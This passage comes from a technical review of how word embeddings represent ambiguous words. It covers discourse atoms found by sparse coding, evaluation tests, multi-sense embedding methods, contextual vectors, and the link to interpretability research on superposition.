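The results for two other words are similar. "Chair" has sensible atoms for sitting, committees and academic degrees, followed by one for hospital specialities and one for protesters. "Bank" has good atoms for financial institutions and rivers, but the other three are about believing and understanding, South Asian place names, and the occult. None of its five atoms covers an aircraft banking in a turn.

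K-SVD allows negative coefficients, but nearly all were positive. This agrees with the claim that sense vectors combine with non-negative weights. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics in which a word appears explain its uses better than the topics in which it doesn't. The atoms for a word also tend to point in quite different directions. The greedy step encourages this, because once the program has subtracted one clothing atom, a second one has little left to match.

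The number of missing senses still in the vector depends on the disputed weights. In 2016, Arora and colleagues proposed showing a person the 20 atoms closest to a word, and said that this usually turned up senses missing from the first five. Among 2,000 random directions, the twentieth closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.13 with it. For a word with two perpendicular senses, the rarer sense reaches that cosine if it accounts for at least 12% of uses under the 2018 formula, or 2% under the 2016 formula. Real atoms cluster around related topics, so the required cosine is probably higher, but a list of 20 should still reveal much rarer senses if the 2016 weights are right than if the 2018 weights are.

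### Topics that many words share

An atom differs from a sense vector. The clothing atom summarises what "tie", "blouse", "waistcoat" and many other words have in common, so it can't contain whatever distinguishes a necktie from a skirt. Arora and colleagues hoped that the atom would still have an inner product close to 1 with the vector that the clothing sense of "tie" would have received on its own. If it does, the atom is a good substitute for that vector when finding the sense.

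With 2,000 atoms, the method can represent more than 2,000 senses, because each sense is a pair of a word and an atom. "Tie" and "skirt" each form a different pair with the clothing atom, and 60,000 words with five atoms each make up to 300,000 pairs. But if two senses of a word belong to the same topic, both fall under one atom and the method can't tell them apart. WordNet makes many such distinctions. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found that the method gives few senses compared with WordNet. When they raised the number of atoms beyond a few thousand, the extra ones were mostly repetitions.

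Khodak and colleagues added a step called sense purification. For each pair of a word and one of its atoms, a program looks for a small group of words that are close to the word, to the atom and to one another. For "fox", this separated the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. A broad media topic might easily have merged the two.

The atoms for jazz, rock and country music are closer to one another than to any atom for mathematics, so Arora and colleagues looked for coarser topics by running sparse coding again on the atoms themselves. They allowed 200 second-level directions and let each atom use at most two. The atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of a biology direction and a chemistry direction, and the atom for bike racing combined racing with sports. The vector for "tie" combines directions in the same way, but "tie" refers to clothing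 on one occasion and football on another, whereas biochemistry is about biology and chemistry at once. Sparse coding by itself can't distinguish an ambiguous item from one that combines two subjects.

Sparse coding is closely related to clustering. With k = 1 and the coefficient fixed at 1, k-SVD becomes k-means, the standard algorithm that puts each example in the group with the nearest centre. With k = 5, a word can belong to five groups in different degrees, so the atoms are like the centres of overlapping clusters. Traditional methods of word sense induction (discovering senses without a dictionary) take each target word, such as "tie", and cluster the words that appear around it in the text. Arora and colleagues use the text only once, to train the vectors, and then cluster the whole vocabulary together. They say that working directly with the text is orders of magnitude slower.

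The lists of nearest words also look like the output of a topic model, a program that finds themes in a collection of documents. A conventional topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. By contrast, k-SVD finds discourse atoms from the word vectors alone, without using document boundaries.

### The police lineup test

Arora and colleagues measured how well the atoms capture senses with a test called a police lineup. Students collected 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet and other online dictionaries, and described each sense by eight related words. For the tool or weapon sense of "axe", these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". The program received one of the words and 20 senses, which included all of that word's senses plus others taken at random from other words.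 It had to pick out the senses that belonged to the word.

The program collected the word's atoms and those of its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. For each atom, it scored every candidate by how close its eight related words were to the atom and to the word itself, after subtracting the average closeness to correct for bias. It kept the two best candidates for each atom, pooled them and returned those with the highest scores.

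When the program gave four answers per word, the 2018 version reported 65% precision (the share of answers that were correct) and 75% recall (the share of true senses it found). The 2016 figures were 63% and 70%. Choosing four candidates at random would give about 18% and 20%. The words have 3.5 senses on average, so a program that always gives four answers can have a precision of at most 88%.

Ten graduate students also took the test, with 20 words each. The five native speakers of English averaged 85% precision and 79% recall, and the five non-native speakers averaged 74% and 54%. In the 2016 version, the program scored 76% and 50% when it gave two answers per word, which is why Arora and colleagues compared it to a non-native speaker. That comparison is based on only five non-native speakers, one of whom had a precision of 51% and another 94%.

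The test is easier than discovering senses from scratch because the program chooses from candidates that include the correct ones. The wrong candidates come from unrelated words, so roughly identifying the topics "tie" belongs to is often enough, and the program doesn't need to separate two senses within one topic. The score also includes each candidate's closeness to the word's own vector, which would be useful even without the atoms. Arora and colleagues compared the program with people, random guessing and clustering methods, but not with a program that ranks candidates only by closeness to the word's own vector, so it is hard to say how much the atoms contribute to the 75% recall.

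The clustering methods did little better than chance. Arora and colleagues used software associated with a 2013 paper by Antonio Di Marco and Roberto Navigli. The software builds a graph of the words that occur with the target word and divides the graph into clusters. They tried three clustering algorithms with a range of settings and reported the best results. The clusters made sense as topics, but few matched a recognisable meaning of the word. For example, one cluster for "abstract" was "dog, dogs, breed".

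This is weak evidence that atoms beat clustering in general. Di Marco and Navigli wanted to group web search results, where a useless cluster does no harm because a search for "abstract" returns no pages about dogs. Arora and colleagues say they did not try to improve the clustering methods or the procedure for matching clusters to senses.

The choice of word vectors made little difference, with one exception. In the 2016 version, GloVe vectors lowered precision and recall by less than 1 percentage point, and CBOW vectors lowered them by 2.3 and 4.9 points. SN vectors trained on about 50 billion tokens of web text did slightly worse than those trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. But with Murphy and colleagues' NNSE vectors, precision and recall both fell by 23 points in the 2016 version, and by 25 and 28 points in the 2018 version. NNSE also comes from PMI, so using PMI doesn't guarantee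 that senses can be recovered. The cause of the drop is hard to identify because Arora and colleagues downloaded these vectors ready-made, so the source text may have differed as well as the method.

The published averages also don't separate common senses from rare ones, where the 2016 and 2018 formulas disagree. The disagreement matters because the 2016 program ignored atoms with small coefficients, using a threshold that rose from 0.1 for the most frequent word to 0.3 for the least frequent. If the word vectors have length 1 and the senses are perpendicular, a sense's coefficient equals its cosine with the word's vector. For a sense that accounts for a tenth of a word's uses, the 2016 formula gives 0.46, which is above the threshold for any word. The 2018 formula gives 0.11, so the program would discard the sense for all but the most frequent words.

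### From dictionaries to death records

Arora and colleagues hoped the atoms would help people build dictionaries, especially for languages without a WordNet. In one experiment, a program searched Wikipedia for sentences to illustrate each sense of a word. It represented each sentence by a three-dimensional subspace that approximated its word vectors, and chose the sentences whose subspaces lay closest to the word's atoms. For "ring", the results included a wrestler's ring name, a ring with a 37-carat emerald and a ring in the algebraic sense, which WordNet lacked.

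Khodak and colleagues, who included Arora and Risteski, used atoms to build WordNets for French and Russian. Their program translated a word into English and looked up every sense of each translation. Most of these senses were wrong for the original word. The French "foie", for example, means "liver", and WordNet lists four senses for "liver", including a person who lives in a certain place. The program then built a vector for each candidate sense from translated definitions, examples and related words, and compared it with the original word's vector.

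The program used the atoms in its last step to recover correct senses that had scored too low. It applied a more lenient threshold to rejected candidates that shared an atom with an accepted one and had similar neighbouring words. Khodak and colleagues measured the results on 600 words per language with a score that combines precision and recall but favours precision. The atoms raised the score from 66.2 to 68.4 for French and from 64.5 to 65.2 for Russian. A simpler baseline scored 60.6 and 54.5, and most of the improvement over it came from the better sense vectors, not the atoms.

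Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *xSense*, tried to generate a definition for whichever sense a sentence uses. They replaced k-SVD with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to approximate each word vector as a weighted sum of a few directions. They noted that these directions play the same role as discourse atoms, since k-SVD approximates vectors in the same way. But k-SVD searches for the coefficients of the sum word by word, while the autoencoder computes them in a single pass.

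Their program used the sentence around a word to decide which of the word's five strongest directions mattered, then wrote a definition from the result. For familiar words in new sentences, its definitions scored 40.0 for overlap with those in the Oxford dictionary, against 33.8 for an earlier program that ignored context. For words it had never seen in training, the two programs' scores were nearly equal, at 12.4 and 12.0.

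Social scientists have used the atoms as topics, without trying to recover senses. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, studied written accounts of more than 300,000 suicides, homicides and other violent deaths in the United States. They trained word vectors on the accounts and used k-SVD to find 225 atoms. Their program moves a window along each account. At each position, it averages the word vectors in the window, giving common words less weight, removes the component that all the text shares, and labels the window with the nearest atom. This turns each account into a sequence of topics.

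The official categories don't record some of the topics. One contained words for dirty or cluttered homes, and another contained phrases such as "seemed fine", "ate breakfast" and "watched television". Because atoms and words lie in the same space, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues could also measure how far each topic pointed in the direction that separates language about women from language about men. Topics that pointed more towards women tended to be more common in accounts of women's deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The victim's sex comes from the records, so this correlation checks the atoms without relying on anyone's reading of the word lists.

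Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues chose 225 atoms by balancing three measures: how well the words in each topic belong together, how distinct the topics are, and how much of the variation in the word vectors the atoms explain. In *Talk of Family*, Hardie, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2024) used the same measures on 1,396 interviews with American adults, but chose different numbers of atoms for different questions. They first used 75 to get a few broad themes that were easy to interpret, and found that people without a college degree talked about family more. They then used 200 to find which subjects came up alongside family in individual lines of an interview.

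## Is it better to learn a separate vector for each sense?

Before 2016, researchers who worried about ambiguous words usually trained several vectors for each word, ideally one per sense, which is a more direct solution than sparse coding. These sets of vectors are called multi-prototype or multi-sense embeddings. If a program can recover the senses of "tie" from its ordinary vector, the extra training may be unnecessary, unless separately trained vectors represent the senses better.

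### Clustering a word's contexts

Reisinger and Mooney built several vectors for a word in three steps:

1. Collect every occurrence of the word and describe each one by the words in a ten-word window around it, giving distinctive words more weight than common ones.
2. Sort the occurrences into K clusters, so that those with similar neighbouring words end up together.
3. Average the descriptions in each cluster. The K averages are the word's vectors.

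With K = 1, this method gives each word a single ordinary vector. To compare two words, a program can average the cosines over all pairs of their vectors, or use only the cosine of the closest pair. If the sentences containing the words are available, it can give more weight to the vectors that fit those sentences.

Reisinger and Mooney tested the vectors on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the vectors were built from Wikipedia text, their correlation with the ratings was 0.53 with one vector per word, 0.69 with five clusters per word and 0.76 with twenty. Few words have close to twenty senses, so something besides ambiguity may have contributed to the gain. The result also depended on how the program weighted the neighbouring words. Under a different weighting, the correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 with five clusters, and fell to 0.52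 with fifty.

More clusters also leave fewer occurrences per cluster, and some of the resulting vectors mainly represented outliers. Human raters found the clusters more helpful for words with clearly distinct meanings, such as "cell", than for words with related senses, such as "market".

In 2012, Eric Huang and colleagues replaced the long lists of weighted counts with short trained vectors. Their program trained one vector per word and used these vectors to represent the context of each occurrence. It then clustered each word's contexts, relabelled every occurrence with the number of its cluster, and trained new vectors on the relabelled text. This retraining also changes the vectors of all other words, unlike in the thought experiment behind the linearity assertion. The method was slow, taking a week to learn multiple vectors for 6,000 words from nearly a billion tokens.

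Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, combined the clustering and the training. In their method, each word has one general vector, used when it is a neighbour of another word, and several sense vectors, each with its own cluster centre. Whenever the program meets a word in the text, it does the following:

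1. Average the general vectors of up to five words on each side.
2. Choose the sense whose cluster centre has the highest cosine with this average, and update the centre to include the new context.
3. Carry out one skip-gram training step on that sense's vector and the neighbours' general vectors.

The program chooses senses better as the vectors improve, which can't happen if everything is clustered in advance. Training 300-dimensional vectors with three senses per word took 6 hours on one machine, compared with 1.5 hours for ordinary skip-gram.

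A second version lets the number of senses vary. A word gets its first sense when it first occurs, and a new one whenever the cosine between its context and every existing centre is below a threshold. Neelakantan and colleagues set the threshold at −0.5, so a context must be more than 120 degrees from every centre to create a new sense. Three directions can't all be that far apart, so no word could have more than two senses if its centres stayed fixed. "Net" nevertheless ended up with four, about subtraction, income, ball games and television, which is possible only because the centres move during training. The number of senses therefore depends partly on how training goes.

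The fixed version can separate out a meaning that is hard to see in a single vector, but it can also split one meaning across two vectors. Both happened with "plant". The words nearest to its single skip-gram vector were all biological, such as "flowering" and "fungus". With three sense vectors, one was close to "refinery", "reactor" and "factory", but the other two were both botanical, one for soil and seeds and one for the Latin names of plant families.

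### Senses as lines that sentences share

Averaging the vectors of the words around "tie" mixes the evidence about its sense with whatever else the sentence is about. *Geometry of Polysemy* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) instead represents each sentence as a low-dimensional subspace close to the vectors of its words.

Suppose one sentence is about a silk tie at a wedding and another about a tie a detective found in a car. The averages of their word vectors could be far apart, because weddings have little to do with cars or detectives. But if both sentences also contain words about clothing, both subspaces should nearly contain the clothing direction. As with atoms, such an overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

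Mu and his co-authors found that when sentences use a word in the same sense, their subspaces tend to intersect along a line. The clustering algorithm in *Geometry of Polysemy*, K-Grassmeans, looks for K such lines and assigns each sentence to the line closest to its subspace. These assignments make it possible to learn a separate vector for each sense of a word. Discourse atoms are geometrically similar, except that each atom is a direction shared by many words rather than by many sentences containing one word.

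### What the choice changes

All of these methods require researchers to set either the number of senses or a threshold that largely determines it, just as Arora and colleagues set a maximum of five atoms per word.

The clearest advantage of atoms is that they link the senses of different words. Clustering the contexts of "tie" and "cap" separately gives each word numbered senses but doesn't record that sense 2 of "tie" and sense 1 of "cap" are both about clothing. Reisinger and Mooney had suggested adding such links. Atoms provide them automatically, because the two words share the clothing atom. The drawback is that two senses within one topic also share an atom, whereas separate clusters could in principle distinguish them.

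Atoms also take little extra storage. In Neelakantan and colleagues' method, a word with three senses needs seven vectors: one general vector, three sense vectors and three cluster centres. Storing 2,000 atoms and five coefficients per word adds only about 7% to the space taken by ordinary 300-dimensional vectors for 60,000 words. k-SVD also requires only the vectors, so anyone who has downloaded them can use the method without the billions of words they were trained on.

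Rare senses cause different problems for the two approaches. A sense that accounts for 2% of a word's 100,000 occurrences has 2,000 occurrences, which should be enough to train a separate vector if the clustering separates them from the other 98,000. The same sense would contribute very little to the word's ordinary vector. If the senses were perpendicular, its cosine with that vector would be 0.02 under the 2018 formula and 0.15 under the 2016 one.

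If a word occurs 1,000 times and one sense accounts for a fifth of its uses, a vector trained on those 200 occurrences would be noisy. But the sense's cosine with the word's ordinary vector would be 0.24 or 0.57, and sparse coding would also use evidence from many other words to find the sense's atom. Clustering therefore depends more on how many times a sense occurs, while sparse coding depends more on the sense's share of the word's uses.

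Clustering may miss a rare sense even with plenty of occurrences. If a program has to divide the contexts of "plant" into three groups, splitting the botanical contexts in two may give a better fit than isolating a small group with another meaning.

### When a cluster's centre is a poor sense vector

Arora and colleagues found that using the centre of a cluster as the vector for the sense it captures can fail. They took 1,000 random windows containing "access" from Wikipedia, estimated a discourse vector for each from the words in it, and divided these vectors into five clusters. The four words nearest to one centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the", and the four nearest to another were "and", "provide", "providing" and "a".

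The linear map from their first theorem fixed this by reducing the influence of what all text has in common, which made each cluster's own subject visible. Afterwards, the words nearest to the first of these centres were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide", and those nearest to the other were "providing", "provide", "opportunities" and "provision".

The example supports the map better than the clusters. Arora and colleagues show only two of the five centres, and these look like variations on one meaning, so they don't demonstrate that the clusters captured different senses of "access". The problem also doesn't affect every multi-prototype method. Huang and colleagues trained new vectors after clustering, and Neelakantan and colleagues used the centres only to choose a sense. Reisinger and Mooney did use centres as sense vectors, but they had already given common words less weight.

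### Choosing a sense for one sentence

A list of atoms for "tie" doesn't tell a program which of them applies in a particular sentence. Arora and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate this. For a word w, an atom a and a context c, they calculate

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | c) / p(a).

The left side is the probability that the word has the sense represented by atom a, given the sentence. The sign ∝ means that the program works out the right side for each of the word's atoms and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The three quantities on the right are:

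- p(a | w), how often the word has this sense in general. The program uses the atom's coefficient in the word's vector.
- p(a | c), how well the atom fits the sentence. The program uses the exponential of the inner product between the atom and a weighted average of the sentence's word vectors, as the random-walk model suggests.
- p(a), how well the atom fits text in general. The program estimates it from a random sample of contexts.

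The formula follows if the word and the rest of the sentence are independent once the atom is known. Both p(a | w) and p(a | c) reflect how common the atom is, so the formula divides by p(a) to avoid counting this twice.

Suppose "tie" has only two atoms, clothing with a coefficient of 0.1 and football with a coefficient of 0.9, and the two topics are equally common overall. In a sentence about a wedding, suppose the inner product is 3 with the clothing atom and 0 with the football atom. The clothing atom's score is 0.1 × e³, or about 2.0, and the football atom's is 0.9. The probability of the clothing sense is about 69%, even though only one use in ten has that sense.

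This calculation assumes that the coefficients equal the frequencies of the senses, which is true only if the disputed 2018 formula is right. If real vectors follow the 2016 formula, a sense with 10% of the uses has about 34% of the total weight, and the program would use 34% as its frequency. It would then give the clothing sense a probability of 91% in the wedding sentence. In a sentence with no evidence for either sense, it would give a probability of 34% instead of the correct 10%.

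The program adds up all of the word's atoms, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing only the most probable one. It uses the sum as the word's vector in that sentence. "Tie" then has a different vector in each sentence, although the program has learned only one vector for it. The new vector is made only of atoms, so if "tie" and "skirt" both matched the clothing atom perfectly, their new vectors would be identical.

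### Grouping sentences by sense

Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with multi-prototype methods on a task from SemEval 2010, one of a series of shared tests for language programs. In this task, a program receives an ambiguous word and about 40 short texts that use it, and must group the texts by the word's sense.

The task has two scores because either one alone would reward a useless strategy. If 32 of 40 texts use one sense of a word and the other eight use another, a program that puts all 40 in one group gets an F-score of about 80 out of 100. The F-score compares pairs of texts, and most pairs share a sense. The program's V-measure is zero because that score requires the groups to separate the senses. A program that puts every text in its own group has an F-score of zero but a V-measure of about 24.

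| Method | Groups | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | – | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | – | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| Mu and colleagues | 2 | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Mu and colleagues | 5 | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| Arora and colleagues | 2 | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Arora and colleagues | 3 | 7.4 | 55.8 |
| Arora and colleagues | 4 | 9.9 | 51.9 |
| Arora and colleagues | 5 | 11.5 | 46.4 |

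With four groups, the atoms do better than Neelakantan and colleagues' vectors on both measures, and with five groups they do better than Huang and colleagues' on both. Compared with Mu and colleagues' results for the same number of groups, the atoms have a higher F-score but a lower V-measure, so neither is clearly better. Arora and colleagues describe the comparison for two groups the other way round, but their figures contradict this. All the V-measures are low, below the 24 that putting each text in its own group would score in the invented example.

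### Similarity in context

The other comparison uses Stanford's Contextual Word Similarities (SCWS), which Huang and colleagues created. It contains about 2,000 pairs of words, each word shown in a sentence, with human ratings of how similar the two uses are. For example, a program should give a low similarity rating to the "bank" of a river and a financial "deficit". The program's score is the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ones.

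In Arora and colleagues' table, the atoms score 0.652, slightly below Huang and colleagues' 0.657 and above Mu and colleagues' 0.637. Ordinary skip-gram vectors score 0.622 and GloVe vectors 0.573. Neelakantan and colleagues' vectors score lowest, at 0.567.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Neelakantan and colleagues' own paper, which reports 0.693. The method of comparison may explain much of the gap. The 0.693 comes from averaging over all pairs of senses, weighted by how well each sense fits its sentence. When Neelakantan and colleagues instead picked one sense for each word, the same vectors scored only 0.573. The figure of 0.657 for Huang and colleagues matches the weighted-average score that Neelakantan and colleagues report for them, so the table may be comparing a weighted-average score for one method with a single-sense score for the other.

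Differences in training matter about as much as the choice of method. Neelakantan and colleagues' ordinary 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, which ignore context, also scored 0.652, the same as the atoms. The results support Arora and colleagues' claim that their method is competitive with earlier ones, but don't show that it is better. Arora and colleagues only needed to show that ordinary vectors already contain the senses. They also note that Huang and colleagues had to retrain vectors on the text. Arora and colleagues' own tests also relied partly on the text, because they used vectors computed from each word's average context with the linear map, though they say that common word embeddings perform similarly.

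### Do sense vectors help with real tasks?

Similarity ratings are only a proxy for usefulness. In *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (2015), Li and Jurafsky tested sense vectors as input to programs that do practical language tasks. Their training method assigns each occurrence of a word to either an existing sense or a new one. It is more likely to choose an existing sense the better that sense fits and the more often the word has had it before.

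They took care to compare vectors of equal size. Joining a word's general vector to its sense vector doubles the number of entries, and larger vectors usually do better anyway. These are their scores for single vectors with 100 entries, for joined vectors with 50 + 50 entries, and for single vectors with 300 entries:

| Task | Single, 100 | Joined, 100 | Single, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
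| Classifying relations between nouns | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Relatedness of sentences, simple network | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Relatedness of sentences, LSTM | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| Recognising names | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
| Sentiment, Stanford Treebank | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

Only the gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. Their p-values were between 0.017 and 0.042, which is modest evidence when testing seven set-ups. The gain in sentence relatedness was no longer significant when Li and Jurafsky replaced the simple network with an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it keeps as it processes text. Larger single vectors matched or beat the joined ones in every row except sentence relatedness.

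Separate sense vectors can help a program label parts of speech, because knowing the sense of "tie" often reveals whether it is a noun or a verb. They help less with sentiment, which depends mostly on words like "good" and "bad", whose senses tend to express the same attitude. They also seldom help a program recognise names, because most words aren't names in any of their senses.

Li and Jurafsky suggest that single vectors do so well because they contain information about the different senses mixed together, and a neural network can extract the relevant information. An LSTM is better at this than a simple network, so it gains less from having the senses separated in advance. Their explanation fits the linearity assertion well, though they didn't test how the senses are combined. They caution that better methods of learning senses, or of choosing between them, might produce larger gains.

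### Several vectors for one meaning

Some of the extra vectors don't represent extra senses. Shi, Li and Hu (2017), in *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense*, called this problem "pseudo multi-sense". In one of their examples, Neelakantan and colleagues' method had learned three vectors for "bear". Two were close to animal names, such as "snake" and "hoopoe" for one and "wolf" and "deer" for the other. Only the third, near "afflict" and "promise", represented a different meaning.

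Shi and colleagues detected such duplicates automatically by looking up a vector's neighbours in WordNet and comparing their subject areas and broader categories. They then learned a single linear map that moves duplicate vectors closer together, and reported that this improved the vectors. The detection also makes mistakes, such as assigning one of Huang and colleagues' vectors for "rock" to the category "person".

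As with "paint", whether the two animal vectors for "bear" are an error depends on what counts as a sense. But even defining senses by their neighbouring words wouldn't justify a split that the program made only because it had to find three clusters.

### What happens when the senses are random?

In *Coming to Your Senses*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) questioned the similarity tests used to evaluate sense vectors. They reasoned that if sense vectors raise similarity scores because they represent senses, vectors trained on perfectly labelled senses should raise them most. They trained skip-gram vectors on OntoNotes, a collection of 1.5 million words with hand-labelled senses, and on Wikipedia text with pseudowords. They compared words by averaging over all pairs of sense vectors, one of the best-scoring methods in earlier work.

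Using the correct senses lowered the scores. On OntoNotes, ignoring the senses gave a correlation of 0.447 with WordSim-353, while using them gave 0.413. For pseudowords made from random pairs, the SCWS score fell from 0.643 to 0.552.

Plain averaging may understate the value of true senses, because it gives irrelevant senses as much weight as relevant ones. But even choosing the right sense every time would have improved the score only slightly. The best possible score was roughly that of the vectors from the original text, before any words were merged, which scored 0.66 on SCWS. The single vectors scored 0.643 for random pseudowords and 0.659 for pseudowords designed to imitate related senses, so even merging unrelated words had lowered the score by less than 0.02.

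Dubossarsky and colleagues then assigned occurrences to senses at random. Vectors for these meaningless senses raised the SCWS score from 0.657 to 0.673, almost exactly the gain that Neelakantan and colleagues had reported for plain averaging. They also ran Li and Jurafsky's program, which raised the score from 0.589 to 0.662 with its own sense labels and from 0.574 to 0.662 with the labels shuffled. But random senses for ordinary skip-gram vectors made no difference on WordSim-353.

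Their statistical explanation is that the contexts of two related words tend to vary together, and multiplying one average vector by another misses this shared variation. Splitting each word's occurrences into groups and comparing matching groups would capture it.

However, averaging the cosines over all pairs of sense vectors is equivalent to scaling each sense vector to length 1, averaging the vectors for each word, and taking the inner product of the two averages. It therefore doesn't compare matching groups, and any shared variation is lost again. The gain may instead come from averaging several separately trained vectors, which should cancel some of the noise in each.

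The methods that train separate sense vectors did best on this similarity test when they added those vectors together again. By the same algebra, averaging over all pairs of senses combines each word's sense vectors into a single vector that gives every sense equal weight. Weighting the senses by how well they fit the sentence gives a sum that changes with the context, much like the one Arora and colleagues build from atoms. Choosing one sense for each word scored 0.573, which is worse than the 0.653 for Neelakantan and colleagues' general vectors, which ignore senses.

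### Where separate vectors do help

Dubossarsky and colleagues claim only that word-similarity tests can't show whether sense vectors represent senses well or badly. Ayetiran, Sojka and Novotný (2021), in *EDS-MEMBED*, agree that researchers should also use tests that require a program to identify senses. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in the training text and in how accurately programs label the senses. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *MSD-1030*, built a data set specifically for testing sense vectors because suitable tests were lacking.

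Choosing a dictionary sense for a word in a sentence is one task that calls for separate vectors, because atoms are too coarse for it. A program can make the choice by comparing the sentence with a vector for each sense that WordNet lists. Ayetiran and colleagues trained such vectors on about 2.4 million words of text with sense labels. They added related words from WordNet to the text, such as "divorce" next to "marry", so that the program could learn about rare senses. The resulting vectors did better than sense vectors trained without the added words on 10 of 11 data sets, six of which tested the choice of senses. This comparison doesn't measure the advantage of sense vectors over a single vector for each word.

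Separate vectors also help someone look for words related to a minority sense, as Reisinger and Mooney's raters found. The raters judged individual words, so the averaging artefact can't explain their preference. The gain in part-of-speech tagging doesn't depend on similarity scores either, although Li and Jurafsky didn't check whether random senses would also produce it.

### A new vector for every occurrence

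In 2018, ELMo and BERT, two neural networks trained on large amounts of text, made a third approach common, which computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it and doesn't need a list of senses. BERT still starts with a fixed vector for each token, but its later layers change that vector according to the context. Computing vectors from context removes a limitation that *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) states. A weighted average of sense vectors summarises a word's use across a whole text collection, but it doesn't identify the sense of any one occurrence.

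Contextual vectors still reflect ambiguity. *Shades of meaning* (2023) reports that the vectors for different occurrences of a word are more spread out when the word is ambiguous. The spread may be even greater for words with related senses than for words with unrelated meanings. Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*, note that researchers often demonstrate contextual vectors using unrelated meanings. They instead compared the vectors with human judgements of related senses.

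A continuous spread of vectors suits the view that words don't have a definite number of senses. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins as saying, "I don't believe in word senses". There are many ways to group a word's uses, and the paper argues that a good model should capture variation in meaning without a fixed list of senses. The model could, for example, represent a word as a region of space or as a classifier that decides where the word applies. This objection applies to both separate sense vectors and a limit of five atoms per word.

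In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced Backpack language models, which brought back explicit sense vectors. A Backpack learns several fixed vectors for every word in its vocabulary (16 in the main experiments). To represent a position in a text, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, using non-negative weights that a neural network computes from the context. This sum resembles the one in the linearity assertion, but it is built into the model, and its weights change from one sentence to the next. Training doesn't tie the 16 vectors to dictionary senses, and they tend to capture different aspects of a word's use, such as its related words and the words likely to follow it.

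## Is this what interpretability researchers mean by superposition?

Arora and colleagues wrote that a word's senses lie in "linear superposition" inside its vector. They meant a weighted sum, as a physicist would. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks represent and compute, now use "superposition" in a narrower sense. The 2,000 discourse atoms fit that sense fairly well, but the claim that a word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors doesn't depend on it.

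### More features than dimensions

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for a given input. If an input has two features with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is

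x₁ · W₁ + x₂ · W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. A network has feature superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions.

At most 300 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 300 dimensions, so in a larger set of features, some must overlap. Measuring one feature then picks up traces of others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

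*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (a third of a unit of red) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (one unit of red and two-thirds each of green and blue). But if no colour may mix more than two of the three, salmon isn't allowed and each point stands for a single colour. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features, as long as the three never all occur together.

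Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial data with known features and trained small networks to compress the features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction ended with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When all 20 features were always active, a network with five dimensions stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

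### Credit for the idea, but not for a demonstration

Elhage and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues' work as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. They credit it with suggesting that an ambiguous word's vector may be a superposition of vectors for its meanings, and with extending this idea to many discourse atoms. They add that Gabriel Goh generalised the atoms to other kinds of embedding in 2016. But they say they know of no work before their own that unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in a neural network.

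These statements are compatible, because a demonstration requires knowing the true features. Arora and colleagues knew the true senses only for pseudowords, and the two senses of a single pseudoword fit easily in 300 dimensions. They found far more atoms than dimensions, but there is no list of true atoms to compare them with.

The experiment with 30,000 merged pairs came closest, because each pseudoword's vector was roughly a sum of two of 60,000 known directions. But the predictions were less accurate than with ten pairs, and Arora and colleagues don't report trying to identify the two original words from a pseudoword's vector.

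### A sum of senses needs no crowding

Suppose "tie" were the only ambiguous word in English and had two senses. Its vector could still be a weighted sum of two sense vectors, even if these were perpendicular and hundreds of dimensions were unused. The linearity assertion would be true, and it would not require more features than dimensions.

Feature superposition could also occur without ambiguous words. If every word had exactly one sense, sparse coding might still find 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, because an unambiguous word such as "biochemist" can belong to several topics.

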